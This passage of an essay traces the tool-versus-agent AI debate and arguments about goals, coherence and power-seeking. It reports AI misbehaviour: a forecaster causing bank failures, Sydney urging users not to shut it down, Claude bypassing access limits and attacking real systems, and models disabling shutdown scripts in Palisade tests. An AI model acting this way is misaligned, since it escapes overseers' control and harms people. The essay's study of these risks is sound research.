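Yudkowsky replied that finding good plans is the difficult and dangerous step, whoever carries them out. Google Maps can search a road network with standard methods, but a program that planned cures for diseases could not check every possible action. It would need clever methods for deciding which plans to consider, and the plan it chose would depend on those methods as well as on the user's request.

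He gave the example of Rubik's Cube. Anyone can calculate exactly what a sequence of turns does to the cube, yet researchers needed about thirty years to find a method that always solves it in 20 moves or fewer. A planner that did better than people at such problems would have to invent methods its programmers had not thought of.

Users might also be unable to judge the plans. If the program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein will fold as the program predicts, so their approval of the plan would add little protection.

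Programmers could require the program to explain itself, but then it has to choose between possible explanations, and it might choose them for their effect on the reader. Suppose a program must report whether a bank will survive the month, and its training rewards whichever report is most likely to prove right. A report that the bank will survive is right 80% of the time. A report that it will fail is right 95% of the time, because depositors who read it rush to take their money out. The program does better by reporting a failure, although the bank would probably have survived otherwise, and it can cause that failure just by displaying an answer.

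Karnofsky could reply that this program isn't a tool in his sense, because it chooses what to report based on the effect the report will have. He would be right, but then people can't recognise tool AI just by seeing that it only displays answers. They also need to know whether the program takes the effects of its report into account, which depends on how engineers built and trained it.

Yudkowsky also disputed the premise that software typically gives advice rather than acting on its own. Computers reallocate memory without a person's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People mostly notice the programs that give them advice, so those seem more typical than they are.

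Part of Yudkowsky's reply was a prediction. He expected that he could show how any precise design for such a program would go wrong, because most designs people had brought him did. Those failures are some evidence about the next design, but a design unlike the earlier ones might not share their faults.

### Why customers might prefer agents

Karnofsky had considered that somebody might build an agent to gain power before rivals did. He thought a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expected agents to spread simply because customers would want them, since people would rather be driven somewhere than get good directions and drive themselves.

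Part of Gwern's case is true by definition. Gwern wrote that agents "will by definition be better at actions" than tools, and offered what the essay calls a trivial proof that they can also match tools at everything else. An agent can always choose just to display an answer, so its options include all of the tool's options:

best result open to an agent ≥ best result open to a tool

This is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. An agent has more possible actions, so it can do at least as well as a tool, but it can also make worse mistakes. Gwern accepted that an agent would need enough data to learn when not to act. Even the best agent may do no better than the best tool, in which case there is no gain from choosing the agent.

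The economic argument is a prediction, and it has a much better basis. If a person has to approve each step, the time they take limits how fast the whole process can go:

largest possible speed-up = 1 / (the person's share of the total time)

If a person takes up half the time a trading system needs to make a decision, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. The person's share of the time also grows as the software improves. Suppose software does a task in 60 minutes and a person checks the result in 10. If better software does the task in one minute, checking rises from 14% of the total time to 91%, and a firm that stops checking can work 11 times as fast.

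The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also predicted that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because they could choose what to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became better than any of them by playing against itself.

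Much of the other evidence for this prediction depends on a very broad sense of "action". Gwern counts a neural network's attention mechanism, which determines how much weight each part of the input gets, as a way for the network to choose actions. Attention makes networks better at translation, but a translation program that uses it still only displays a translation. Someone who concludes from this that a program would become more intelligent by acting in the world without supervision is using "action" in two senses.

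### How the predictions stood in 2012 and 2023

In 2012, there was little evidence to test Karnofsky's and Yudkowsky's predictions, because they were about general AI and none existed. Karnofsky's generalisation fitted the programs that people consulted, such as Google Search and Siri, while Yudkowsky's counterexamples fitted the software running in cars and factories.

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) asked readers how the predictions had turned out. One answered that both sides had been "fairly wrong", since AI had become more general than people on the tool side expected but was also "extremely non-agentic". This reader had expected so much general ability to require agency. Another objected that models learn to predict people, who are agents, and that Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had tried to persuade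 users not to shut it down.

Karnofsky was closer to right at that point, because the most general AI system anyone could use answered questions and left people to act on the answers. But he had also predicted that reasonable people would not be tempted to connect such a system to something that acts, and that was already proving wrong. A commenter on West's post noted that people on the internet had quickly done so themselves.

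Gwern's prediction about intelligence looked weakest. Gwern had written that a tool can only give its best guess from the data it has. GPT-3 had chosen none of the text it learned from, and GPT-4 had learned mostly in the same way, yet their guesses were far better than the essay implied.

In a later note, Gwern described how well GPT-3 could imitate agents and counted such imitation as a form of reinforcement learning, the method the essay associated with agents. This is a fair warning about what a text predictor might do. But if such imitation makes GPT-3 an agent when we score the claim that agents learn better than tools, almost no evidence could refute that claim. Mises's theorem had the same problem once any odd taste counted as an earlier use of Bitcoin.

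### Text predictors that play characters

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had both imagined a program that searches for the best action. The reader who found GPT-4 surprisingly non-agentic had noticed something neither of them had described. A language model predicts how a text will continue, and it can do this well, including when the text is about someone searching for the best action.

In September 2022, a writer using the name janus proposed calling language models simulators. Suppose somebody asks a model to continue a conversation between a woman selling a car and a man buying it. The model writes her arguments for a high price and his for a low one. Each character pursues a goal, but it would be odd to say that the model wants either price. The writer compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters to the things that move according to them.

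On this account, a model trained only to predict text fits none of the older categories well. Karnofsky's tool displays the action with the highest score, but the model displays a likely continuation, which may contain bad advice if people often write bad advice in that context. The model isn't an ordinary agent either, because its training compares its predictions with text that people have already written and so doesn't reward it for influencing what comes next. An agent that cared about predicting text might steer conversations towards predictable subjects.

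janus used "simulator" to describe models trained only by prediction. Companies now also reward models for correct answers and finished tasks, and the argument about predictable text does not apply to that part of their training. Saying that chatbots have no goals of their own because they are simulators, and simulators have none, would therefore be another argument from definition. Researchers have to study the models to find out what this training turns them into.

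A model can also cause harm without wanting anything. If it writes the next move of a character who is breaking into a computer, and another program carries out that move, the break-in is real.

### From a chatbot to an agent

Programmers turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. An ordinary program sends the model a request and a list of actions the model can request, such as searching the web or running code. If the model replies with code to run, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which writes the next step. The loop continues until the model writes that the task is finished.

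The model on its own still only produces text, but the loop as a whole acts because the program carries out what the model writes. Tallinn warned about a very similar "master" program in 2011, though he did not describe one that gets its instructions from a text predictor, with a goal that the user has typed in ordinary English.

Dario Amodei, who also took part in the 2011 phone call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, came closer to foreseeing the general difficulty. He doubted the institute's whole framework of friendly and unfriendly AI, and thought it most likely that "these concepts just won't apply at all to what actually happens".

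By late 2026, companies were openly selling agents of this kind, and programmers used them every day. Karnofsky had expected that anyone who released an agent would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety. But he had also described a gradual route, in which people would let a tool take a few safe actions to collect data, then give it more autonomy as they saw that it worked. Developers have done something like this, though not only to collect data. When OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing system, in January 2025, the system frequently asked users to confirm before it continued.

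One of West's readers had said they would admit to having been very wrong if, five years later, the most advanced systems were still "basically autocomplete", unable to act over many steps without people or to learn as they went along, and nobody had deliberately slowed progress. The five years end in April 2028, but coding agents already act over many steps without people. Whether they learn as they go along is more doubtful, though the reader would have to concede only if the systems could do neither.

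| Prediction | 2012 | 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI will by default display answers and leave acting to people (Karnofsky) | Open | Mostly right | Right for ordinary chat, wrong for much programming |
| Reasonable people won't be tempted to connect it to something that acts (Karnofsky) | Open | Failing | Wrong |
| Limiting AI to suggestions leaves most of the safety problem unsolved (Yudkowsky) | Open | Open | Open |
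| Customers will prefer agents (Gwern) | Not yet made | Open | Right where the work is valuable enough |
| Agents will be more intelligent than tools (Gwern) | Not yet made | Looked wrong | Partly right |

The last prediction has become somewhat more plausible again because rewarding models for correct results greatly improved their reasoning. But this training starts with a model that has already learned from a vast amount of fixed text.

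Yudkowsky's prediction is still untested. Developers went on to build agents, so nobody has found out how safe a superhuman planner would be if it could only make suggestions.

Karnofsky was right that the step that carries out an action can be separated, a point the table leaves out. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or work in a loop. But because the step is separable, it is also easy to add.

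The qualification about valuable work comes from Anthropic's own figures, which the programmer Willison quotes in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*. In 2025, the company found that agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats and that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many, so someone who wants a recipe has no reason to pay for the extra tokens.

### What people now mean by "agent"

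Willison has collected definitions of "agent" for years. He defines one as a language model "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where the tools are programs the model can use. In their textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth define an agent as something that acts in an environment, and their examples include worms, thermostats and countries.

In October 2025, Willison had just accepted that it was the year of agents when he heard the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy say that agents would take about a decade. Willison realised that they were using different definitions. Karpathy meant something that people could hire like an employee or an intern, and Willison agreed that nobody would have that in 2025. Like the two men arguing about the falling tree, they agreed about what existed.

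Other disputes are harder to settle in this way because people draw practical conclusions from the label. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said on American television that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. He also said that it could take power away from people. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, called this view wrong. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, and that regulates and reflects on its own conduct. She thinks machines cannot currently do these things and concludes that AI is a tool.

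| What makes something an agent | Thermostat | Chatbot that only writes replies | Model writing code in a loop, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acts in an environment (Poole and Mackworth) | Yes | Yes, if replying counts as acting | Yes |
| It is a language model that calls tools in a loop to achieve a goal (Willison) | No | No | Yes |
| People could hire it like an employee (Karpathy) | No | No | Not yet |
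| It has forethought and intentions, and regulates and reflects on its conduct (Margaryan) | No | No | No, in her view |

Margaryan's main concern is responsibility. She objects to calling AI a collaborator because that treats people and machines as equals, and she wants people to set the aims and keep control. These are good reasons to hold companies responsible for what their systems do, but they don't depend on denying that the systems act, since people also hold a dog's owner responsible when the dog bites someone.

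Her essay also describes AI as a tool that "should remain firmly under human control". This is a recommendation, so it doesn't show that AI will stay under control. A system could lack intentions in her sense and still delete the wrong files while unsupervised.

Harari's argument has the opposite gap. A chess program makes decisions by itself and produces moves nobody has thought of, but it has no way to take power from anyone. Whether an AI system could take power depends on what it can do, what people connect it to, and whether they could stop it.

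Some researchers prefer a third category. In 2025, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and three colleagues argued in *Science* that large models are cultural and social technologies, comparable to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is misleading to think of them mainly as intelligent agents. The comparison emphasizes that a model lets people use what many others have written, and it suggests studying how earlier technologies of this kind changed societies. It is less helpful for understanding a model running in a loop, because such a model can try another method when one fails, which a printed book can't do. But the category also includes bureaucracies, which take actions that no single person chose, so it doesn't exclude agents as clearly as a comparison with print alone would.

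In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who work on the ethics and governance of AI, proposed rating each AI system separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, instead of choosing between the labels "tool" and "agent". Roughly, autonomy is how far a system works without people, efficacy is how much it can affect its surroundings, goal complexity is how complicated its goals are, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. A self-driving taxi has a lot of autonomy and efficacy but can do only one kind of job. A chatbot without access to other programs can discuss almost anything but has little direct effect. The four ratings describe these two systems much more fully than calling one an agent and the other a tool.

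### What Claude did without anyone intending it

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions on data access, and evading limits on how it could fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

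The incidents would have surprised anyone who applied Karnofsky's conclusion about tools to Claude just because people call AI a tool. They do not refute his reasoning, because tools in his sense only display their results, whereas Claude was taking actions.

In everyday speech, a tool does only what somebody uses it to do. That description fits part of what happened, because people had started the tests and given Claude its work. It does not fit Claude getting around restrictions, because nobody had asked it to do that.

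Someone who called Claude an agent in Willison's sense, a model calling tools in a loop, would have expected it to act, and perhaps to try another way when the first one failed. But they could not have predicted from the definition which restrictions Claude would respect, because a program that stops and asks for help at every restriction can also fit it.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the stronger prediction that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It suggests that people should stop thinking of a screwdriver as just a tool when it can plan its own escape from the toolbox. A system might work around a restriction because it was trained hard to finish its tasks, or because it is bad at judging which restrictions matter. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare models that had received more and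 less training to finish tasks.

The evidence fits less well with the idea that Claude had plans of its own. In September, Anthropic reported on earlier incidents, which it considered more serious, in which Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, except in some cases where they tried to abandon the task. They did not hide what they had done or coordinate with other agents. Anthropic has an interest in describing its product this way, though it also published the record of one incident so that others could examine it.

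That finding is only partly reassuring. Anthropic edited the record of an incident to include stronger signs that the situation was real and not simulated. Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked. A system can therefore harm people while pursuing only the goal somebody gave it.

To predict the October incidents, it would have been more useful to ask what Claude could access, what its training had rewarded, and whether anything other than an instruction could stop it. Claude could submit a form on a real website only because it had access to the live internet.

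The incidents led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic had by then cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, the cutoff lowers Claude's efficacy during the tests but doesn't change its generality or the complexity of its goals. It also makes the tests less like customers' use of Claude, so Anthropic may learn less from them about what Claude does on the live internet.

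## What follows from saying that an AI system has a goal

An AI system that tries another method whenever one fails seems to have a goal. Some arguments for AI risk start from that word and conclude that the system will try to gain power:

- A sufficiently capable AI system has goals.
- A system that has goals maximises a utility function.
- For most utility functions, a system does better if it has more resources and nobody shuts it down.
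- So a sufficiently capable AI system will try to gain resources and avoid shutdown.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system prefers. If the system can't be sure what an action will lead to, it can weight each outcome's number by its probability. The expected utility of an action a is then

EU(a) = Σ P(s) · U(outcome of a in s)

where the sum covers every possible state s of the world. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, illustrates the method with a bet that pays £10 if a coin lands heads and costs £4 if it lands tails. Its expected value in pounds is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4, or 3.

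Omohundro made the first step true by definition, since he called a system an artificial intelligence only if it had goals. The second step is supposed to rest on mathematics.

### Why a capable system might need a utility function

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices maximise expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
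- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the gamble is identical.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the risk of Z is small enough, but not when the risk is large enough.

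An agent that violates these conditions may lose money for nothing. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It swaps its apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple. It now has an apple again and is three pence poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

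This suggested what people call the coherence argument. According to this argument, capable AI systems will not waste resources, so their preferences will meet the four conditions and they will maximise expected utility. Writers on AI safety often said that "coherence theorems" had proved that any agent that does not maximise expected utility can end up wasting resources.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked up the theorems they cited and reported in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. Some of the others do, but they concern an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The closest one, the complete class theorem, assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

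Thornley points out that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot as soon as it contains an extra dollar. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences and does not maximise expected utility. These gaps are easy to overlook because an agent that has to choose will always choose something.

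A gap in an agent's preferences can also lead to a loss. The agent might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone. It can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump of this kind, and that an agent can always follow the policy without acting against a preference if its preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades.

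A commenter on Thornley's post objected that its title, "There are no coherence theorems", depended on a narrow definition of "coherence theorem". Thornley accepted that such theorems exist in a looser sense. But whatever people call the theorems, the premise that every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can end up worse off for no gain is still unproved.

Unlike Thornley, Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work as a prediction of how AI systems will behave. He finds a different gap in the argument, which is that nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any risk of disaster, however tiny. That may be unwise, but the agent does get a lower risk of disaster in return.

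Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid every money pump. Companies compete fiercely, yet their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has the same problem as the buyer of fruit. Boards survive because hardly anyone is in a position to exploit this. People who cheat a company usually give it false information, which would also work on a perfect maximiser. Developers might therefore gain more by teaching a system to recognise fraud than by removing every inconsistency in its preferences. Bales concludes that the danger of exploitation will push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, but perhaps not very far.

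### A utility function for a twitching robot

Suppose that all these objections fail and every capable AI system maximises the expected value of some utility function. This still wouldn't tell anyone what the system will do, because somebody can write a utility function for any behaviour at all. Let h be a complete history of what the system observes and does:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the system would take at that point
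U(h) = 0 otherwise

The system is certain to get a utility of 1 by acting as it would anyway, and no other behaviour could give it more. So it maximises expected utility whatever it does.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of a robot that constantly twitches. It maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches, but nobody would expect it to gather resources. If it breaks down, it has still maximised a function that gives 1 to twitching until that moment. Someone can write such a function only if they already know what the robot would do in every situation, so the function cannot help predict its behaviour.

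The buyer of fruit is also a maximiser. As Bales explains, its utility function could rank a cherry highest at the first trade, a banana at the second and an apple at the third. On that ranking, the buyer got what it wanted each time, and the three pence it paid were a fair price.

This is compatible with Thornley's claim that agents with preferential gaps do not maximise expected utility, because Thornley describes outcomes differently. For Thornley, an egg is the same outcome however the agent got it. The construction treats "the egg, after turning down the egg and a dollar" as a separate outcome with its own number. If we can divide outcomes as finely as we like, we can always find a utility function that fits the agent's choices.

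The argument for power-seeking therefore uses "utility function" in two senses. The second step is certain only if the term covers functions over complete histories, including the twitching robot's. But the third step is plausible only for functions that depend on how the world turns out.

| Step | Any function over complete histories | Function over how the world turns out |
|---|---|---|
| A capable system maximises one | True of every system, capable or not | Needs evidence |
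| Resources and staying on usually help | Not for the twitching robot | Often true |
| So a capable system will seek power | Does not follow | Depends on the evidence |

Shah thought people would probably build systems that pursue goals, so he did not conclude that AI was safe. He based this prediction on what engineers want, and the theorems do not strengthen that reason.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence can be compatible with every behaviour and still make some behaviours more likely. A system that notices it is working against itself may change, and the changes may tend to make it pursue outcomes more consistently. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but points out that the twitching robot isn't optimising anything. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on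 how systems develop, which is an empirical question. A system that removes its inconsistencies could also end up with consistent preferences about its own conduct, such as a preference for never deceiving anyone.

### Goals that more resources would help

We can predict much more from a narrower definition of "goal". Bales describes broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy completely, such as a utility function that adds 1 for every chess game won, whenever and wherever it is played. A system that maximised this function would always have a use for more computers, and it would win fewer games if somebody switched it off.

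"It wants to win at chess" is a fair description of two kinds of system, only one of which would have a reason to resist an engineer. That kind has the goal of winning by any means, including actions away from the board. Actual chess programs are extremely good at winning without having such a goal, because they only search for moves on the board.

Bostrom (2012) set out two claims that many later arguments about AI goals rely on. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares this to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

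*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend orthogonality as a claim about what is possible and then use it as a claim about what is likely. Shuffling a pack of cards could put it in perfect order, but this is very unlikely. To show that a hostile system is probable and not just possible, we need to know which goals training tends to produce.

Instrumental convergence involves a similar step, from the claim that resources would help an agent reach its goal to the claim that the agent will pursue them. Thorstad separates these claims in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* draws much the same distinction, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. More money would help most people with their plans, but they rarely rob banks, because they might fail, they have other things to do, and most of them think it is wrong.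 An AI system might also find that trying to gain power is not worthwhile.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asked what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He found no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and thought these results supported Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe only weakly.

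Critics objected that Gallow had answered a different question, because he compared particular plans with each other. Suppose an agent has ten possible plans, each equally likely to be the best one for a random set of desires, and nine of them begin with earning money. If we compare any two plans, each is equally likely to be the better one, but there is a 90% chance that the best of the ten begins with earning money.

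The critics are right about that, but the 90% depends on how we count the plans. If we split the tenth plan into nine slightly different versions and treat all 18 as equally likely, the figure falls to 50%. Developers also don't pick an AI system's goals at random, so a result about random goals is weak evidence about the goals that training produces.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals favour power, has some truth but may not predict much. Often we can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. A senior government job and a billion dollars both give power, but for different purposes. The claim predicts more if an agent has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any purpose. It is therefore a better guide to a system that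 could overpower everyone than to the systems people use today.

### Müller and Cannon on "intelligence"

The meaning of "intelligence" may also change within the argument. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the case for catastrophe from two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

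Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. A system would need general intelligence, which is like a person's but greater, to escape human control. The premise about goals holds for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a goal that somebody has supplied. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering which battles are worth fighting. If they are right, the two premises don't combine into a valid argument.

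Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program. In stories about AI risk, such a system realises that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. To realise this, it has to reason about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

A system whose goal is to win at Go could understand that people think some things matter more than Go and still not care. A historian can understand why a medieval knight fought a duel over an insult without wanting to fight one. When a system compares possible goals, it has to judge them by some standard, and if its only standard is winning at Go, it will keep preferring to win at Go. Müller and Cannon consider the possibility of moral insight without the motivation to act on it. They reply that anyone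 who relies on this possibility has to defend it, and would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. That may be so, but it removes a premise from the argument for risk without refuting the conclusion. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Haggstrom 2021) also concludes that the argument survives.

The argument that a generally intelligent system would have moral concern may itself rely on a feature that is merely typical of the intelligent beings we know. People are the only generally intelligent beings anyone has met, and they sometimes give up their goals for moral reasons. But they also grow up in families, feel pain and depend on others, which may explain their moral concern at least as well as their intelligence does. If moral concern is part of the definition of general intelligence, a system could fail to meet that definition and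 still outwit everyone. If it isn't, someone has to show that a machine would have it. Intelligence and moral concern occur together in people, but developers may produce one without the other.

Although their argument might suggest less caution, Müller and Cannon accepted that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Training for long tasks

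The best reply to all these objections is that the case for risk doesn't need a definition of "goal". Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Karnofsky criticised, argued in 2023 that a system's ability to complete long tasks goes together with its wanting things "in the behaviorist sense". He meant only that the system keeps steering towards some result when obstacles appear, whatever happens inside it. Long tasks in the real world are full of surprises, so a system that gives up or drifts off course whenever it meets one will not finish.

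Developers who reward finished tasks select for persistence, even if they never mention it or write down a utility function. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has 20 obstacles. A system with a 90% chance of getting past each one finishes the task about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). A system with a 99% chance finishes about 82% of the time, so it is rewarded almost seven times as often.

This also addresses the example of the twitching robot. Nobody would keep a robot that twitches, and training that rewards results would remove the preference for twitching. The utility functions that remain after such training are much more likely to be about outcomes. Here the narrow sense of "goal" comes from how developers train systems, whereas the coherence argument was an attempt to derive it from a theorem.

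Selection for persistence supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument. If "wanting" just means steering past obstacles, then a system that finishes difficult tasks wants something almost by definition. But this doesn't establish that the system will treat an engineer with an off switch as another obstacle. Developers can also reward systems for stopping when told to, or give each task an end, after which there is nothing left to pursue. Whether a system learns "finish the task" or "finish the task within the rules" depends on how often training made it choose between the two, and on whether anyone noticed when it broke the rules.

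Soares's argument predicts that systems will become more persistent as they get better at long tasks. Researchers can check this without first agreeing on what a goal is.

### Measuring how far models pursue goals

In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed measuring how fully a language model uses its abilities to reach a goal someone has given it. They placed models in a simulated world of blocks, where a model might have to measure the blocks and then build as high a tower as it could. They first tested skills such as these separately and worked out how well the model would do on the whole task if it used them fully. In essence, the score is

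(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

For example, suppose random actions produce a 20 cm tower and a model with certain skills could build a 60 cm one. If the model builds a 50 cm tower, it scores 30/40, or 0.75. A less skilled model could score higher by making full use of its skills.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. Each model's goal-directedness score was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something real about the model. But the researchers supplied the goals, so a high score is evidence that a model is diligent, not that it has aims of its own.

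Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such aims in a 2025 paper called "Utility Engineering". They showed models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a set of utilities to each model's answers, allowing for some randomness. The fit was better for larger models than for smaller ones. Cycles like the fruit buyer's also became rare as models got larger, with a probability below 1% in the largest.

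This is better evidence than the construction for the twitching robot, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes beforehand and the fit could have failed, as it often did in smaller models. But consistent answers do not establish that a goal guides a model's actions. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest utility in a little over 60% of cases.

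The most widely reported result was that GPT-4o seemed to value a Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. The researchers inferred this from forced choices, which cannot separate a preference from Thornley's preferential gap. Ariba Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with a neutral answer available, and GPT-4o usually chose it. The forced answers may still reveal a bias that would matter if somebody made GPT-4o choose, but they are poor evidence that it would trade lives at that rate when it had another option.

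Palisade Research has tested directly whether models avoid shutdown. It gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In a September 2025 paper, the group reported that several models sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when their instructions told them to allow it. In one condition, a model did so in 97% of runs.

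The rate varied greatly with the wording. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that, in an earlier version of the experiment, the resistance disappeared when they told the models clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over the problems. This suggests that those models were trying to finish a task and were unsure which instruction mattered more. In Palisade's later experiments, clearer instructions did not always prevent resistance. The results fit Soares's account quite well, since the models treated shutdown as an obstacle to the task, but are weaker evidence that models value their own survival.

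In January 2026, Alexander Hägele and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, reported evidence that points the other way. They asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They ran the same tasks repeatedly and divided each model's error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes from run to run:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

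A model scores 0 on incoherence if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its answers scatter evenly around the right one. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures were. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others.

These results are evidence against the idea that greater ability automatically turns a system into a consistent maximiser. They are less reassuring about rare but serious failures. Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise even while a model makes fewer consistent and inconsistent mistakes, and some of the remaining mistakes may still be consistent. The experiments also measured failure at tasks the researchers had set, whereas a system that successfully pursued an unwanted goal might make no mistakes as judged by that goal.

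### Smiling faces as a goal

Even if developers could give a system exactly one goal, they would still have to specify it. In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested first training simple machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward the more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky predicted that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces.

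Hibbard objected that this assumed an absurdly poor version of his idea. He argued that by the time people can build a superintelligence, they will be able to build recognition that is more accurate than any person's and will not mistake tiny molecular pictures of smiles for real ones. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that "accurate" has no meaning until somebody says which category the machine should recognise. Suppose the training data contains three smiles, marked as positive, and some frowns, cats, boats and cars, marked as negative. Both "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit these examples perfectly, but the second category includes the molecular pictures.

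A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and other things. Any realistic set of examples leaves an enormous number of these divisions possible, just as the five settings of the lamp left eight possible patterns. Which one the machine chooses depends on how it generalises. Hibbard found it obvious that a molecular picture does not count as a smile, but Yudkowsky thought it was obvious to Hibbard because he knew what he wanted the machine to do, and the examples did not contain that knowledge.

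More examples of familiar cases might not help, because technology produces cases that nobody has had to judge before. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose family fought in court over whether to remove the feeding tube that kept her alive after severe brain damage. No set of examples of living and dead people from ancient Greece would show a machine how to decide her case, since nobody there could have survived in her condition. "Alive" has open texture, and people settle such cases by thinking about what they value.

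To show how a learned category can fail, Yudkowsky tells of a neural network that was trained to recognise photographs of hidden tanks but learned to recognise cloudy days instead. He says the story may not be true. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published a real example. They trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still ran skilfully to the right, often passing the coin on the way. Getting the coin and going right were both goals that fitted every training level. The program could still play well in the new levels, but it pursued a different goal from the one the researchers intended.

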